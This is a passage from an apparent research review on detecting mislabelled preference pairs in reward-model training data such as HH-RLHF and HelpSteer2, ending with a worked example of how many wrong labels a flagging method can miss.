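Removing flagged pairs helped on all four datasets, while reversing their labels helped only on HH-RLHF. Wang and colleagues also found that reversing suspect labels helped on that dataset, as did *RLTHF* (2025), which reversed 25% of its labels. When Yeh and Li read 50 flagged pairs from HelpSteer2, they found that many had vague prompts that led to poor answers, which reversing the label can't fix, and that some of the labels were correct.

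There is very little direct evidence that parameter uncertainty finds wrong labels. Wang and colleagues used the average margin, Yeh and Li used a vote, and neither study tested whether a posterior would have found more errors. GPT-4 is also an imperfect standard, since it may make some of the same mistakes as the reward models. Yeh and Li point out that, without verified labels, they can't measure how many bad labels a method misses or how many good ones it flags.

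Carefully relabelling a few hundred flagged and unflagged pairs would provide both numbers. The unflagged pairs matter because they can contain many of the wrong labels even if their error rate is low. Suppose a method flags 10% of a dataset, and relabelling shows that 60% of the flagged labels and 3% of the rest are wrong. The method would still have missed 31% of the wrong labels, because the unflagged group is nine times as large.
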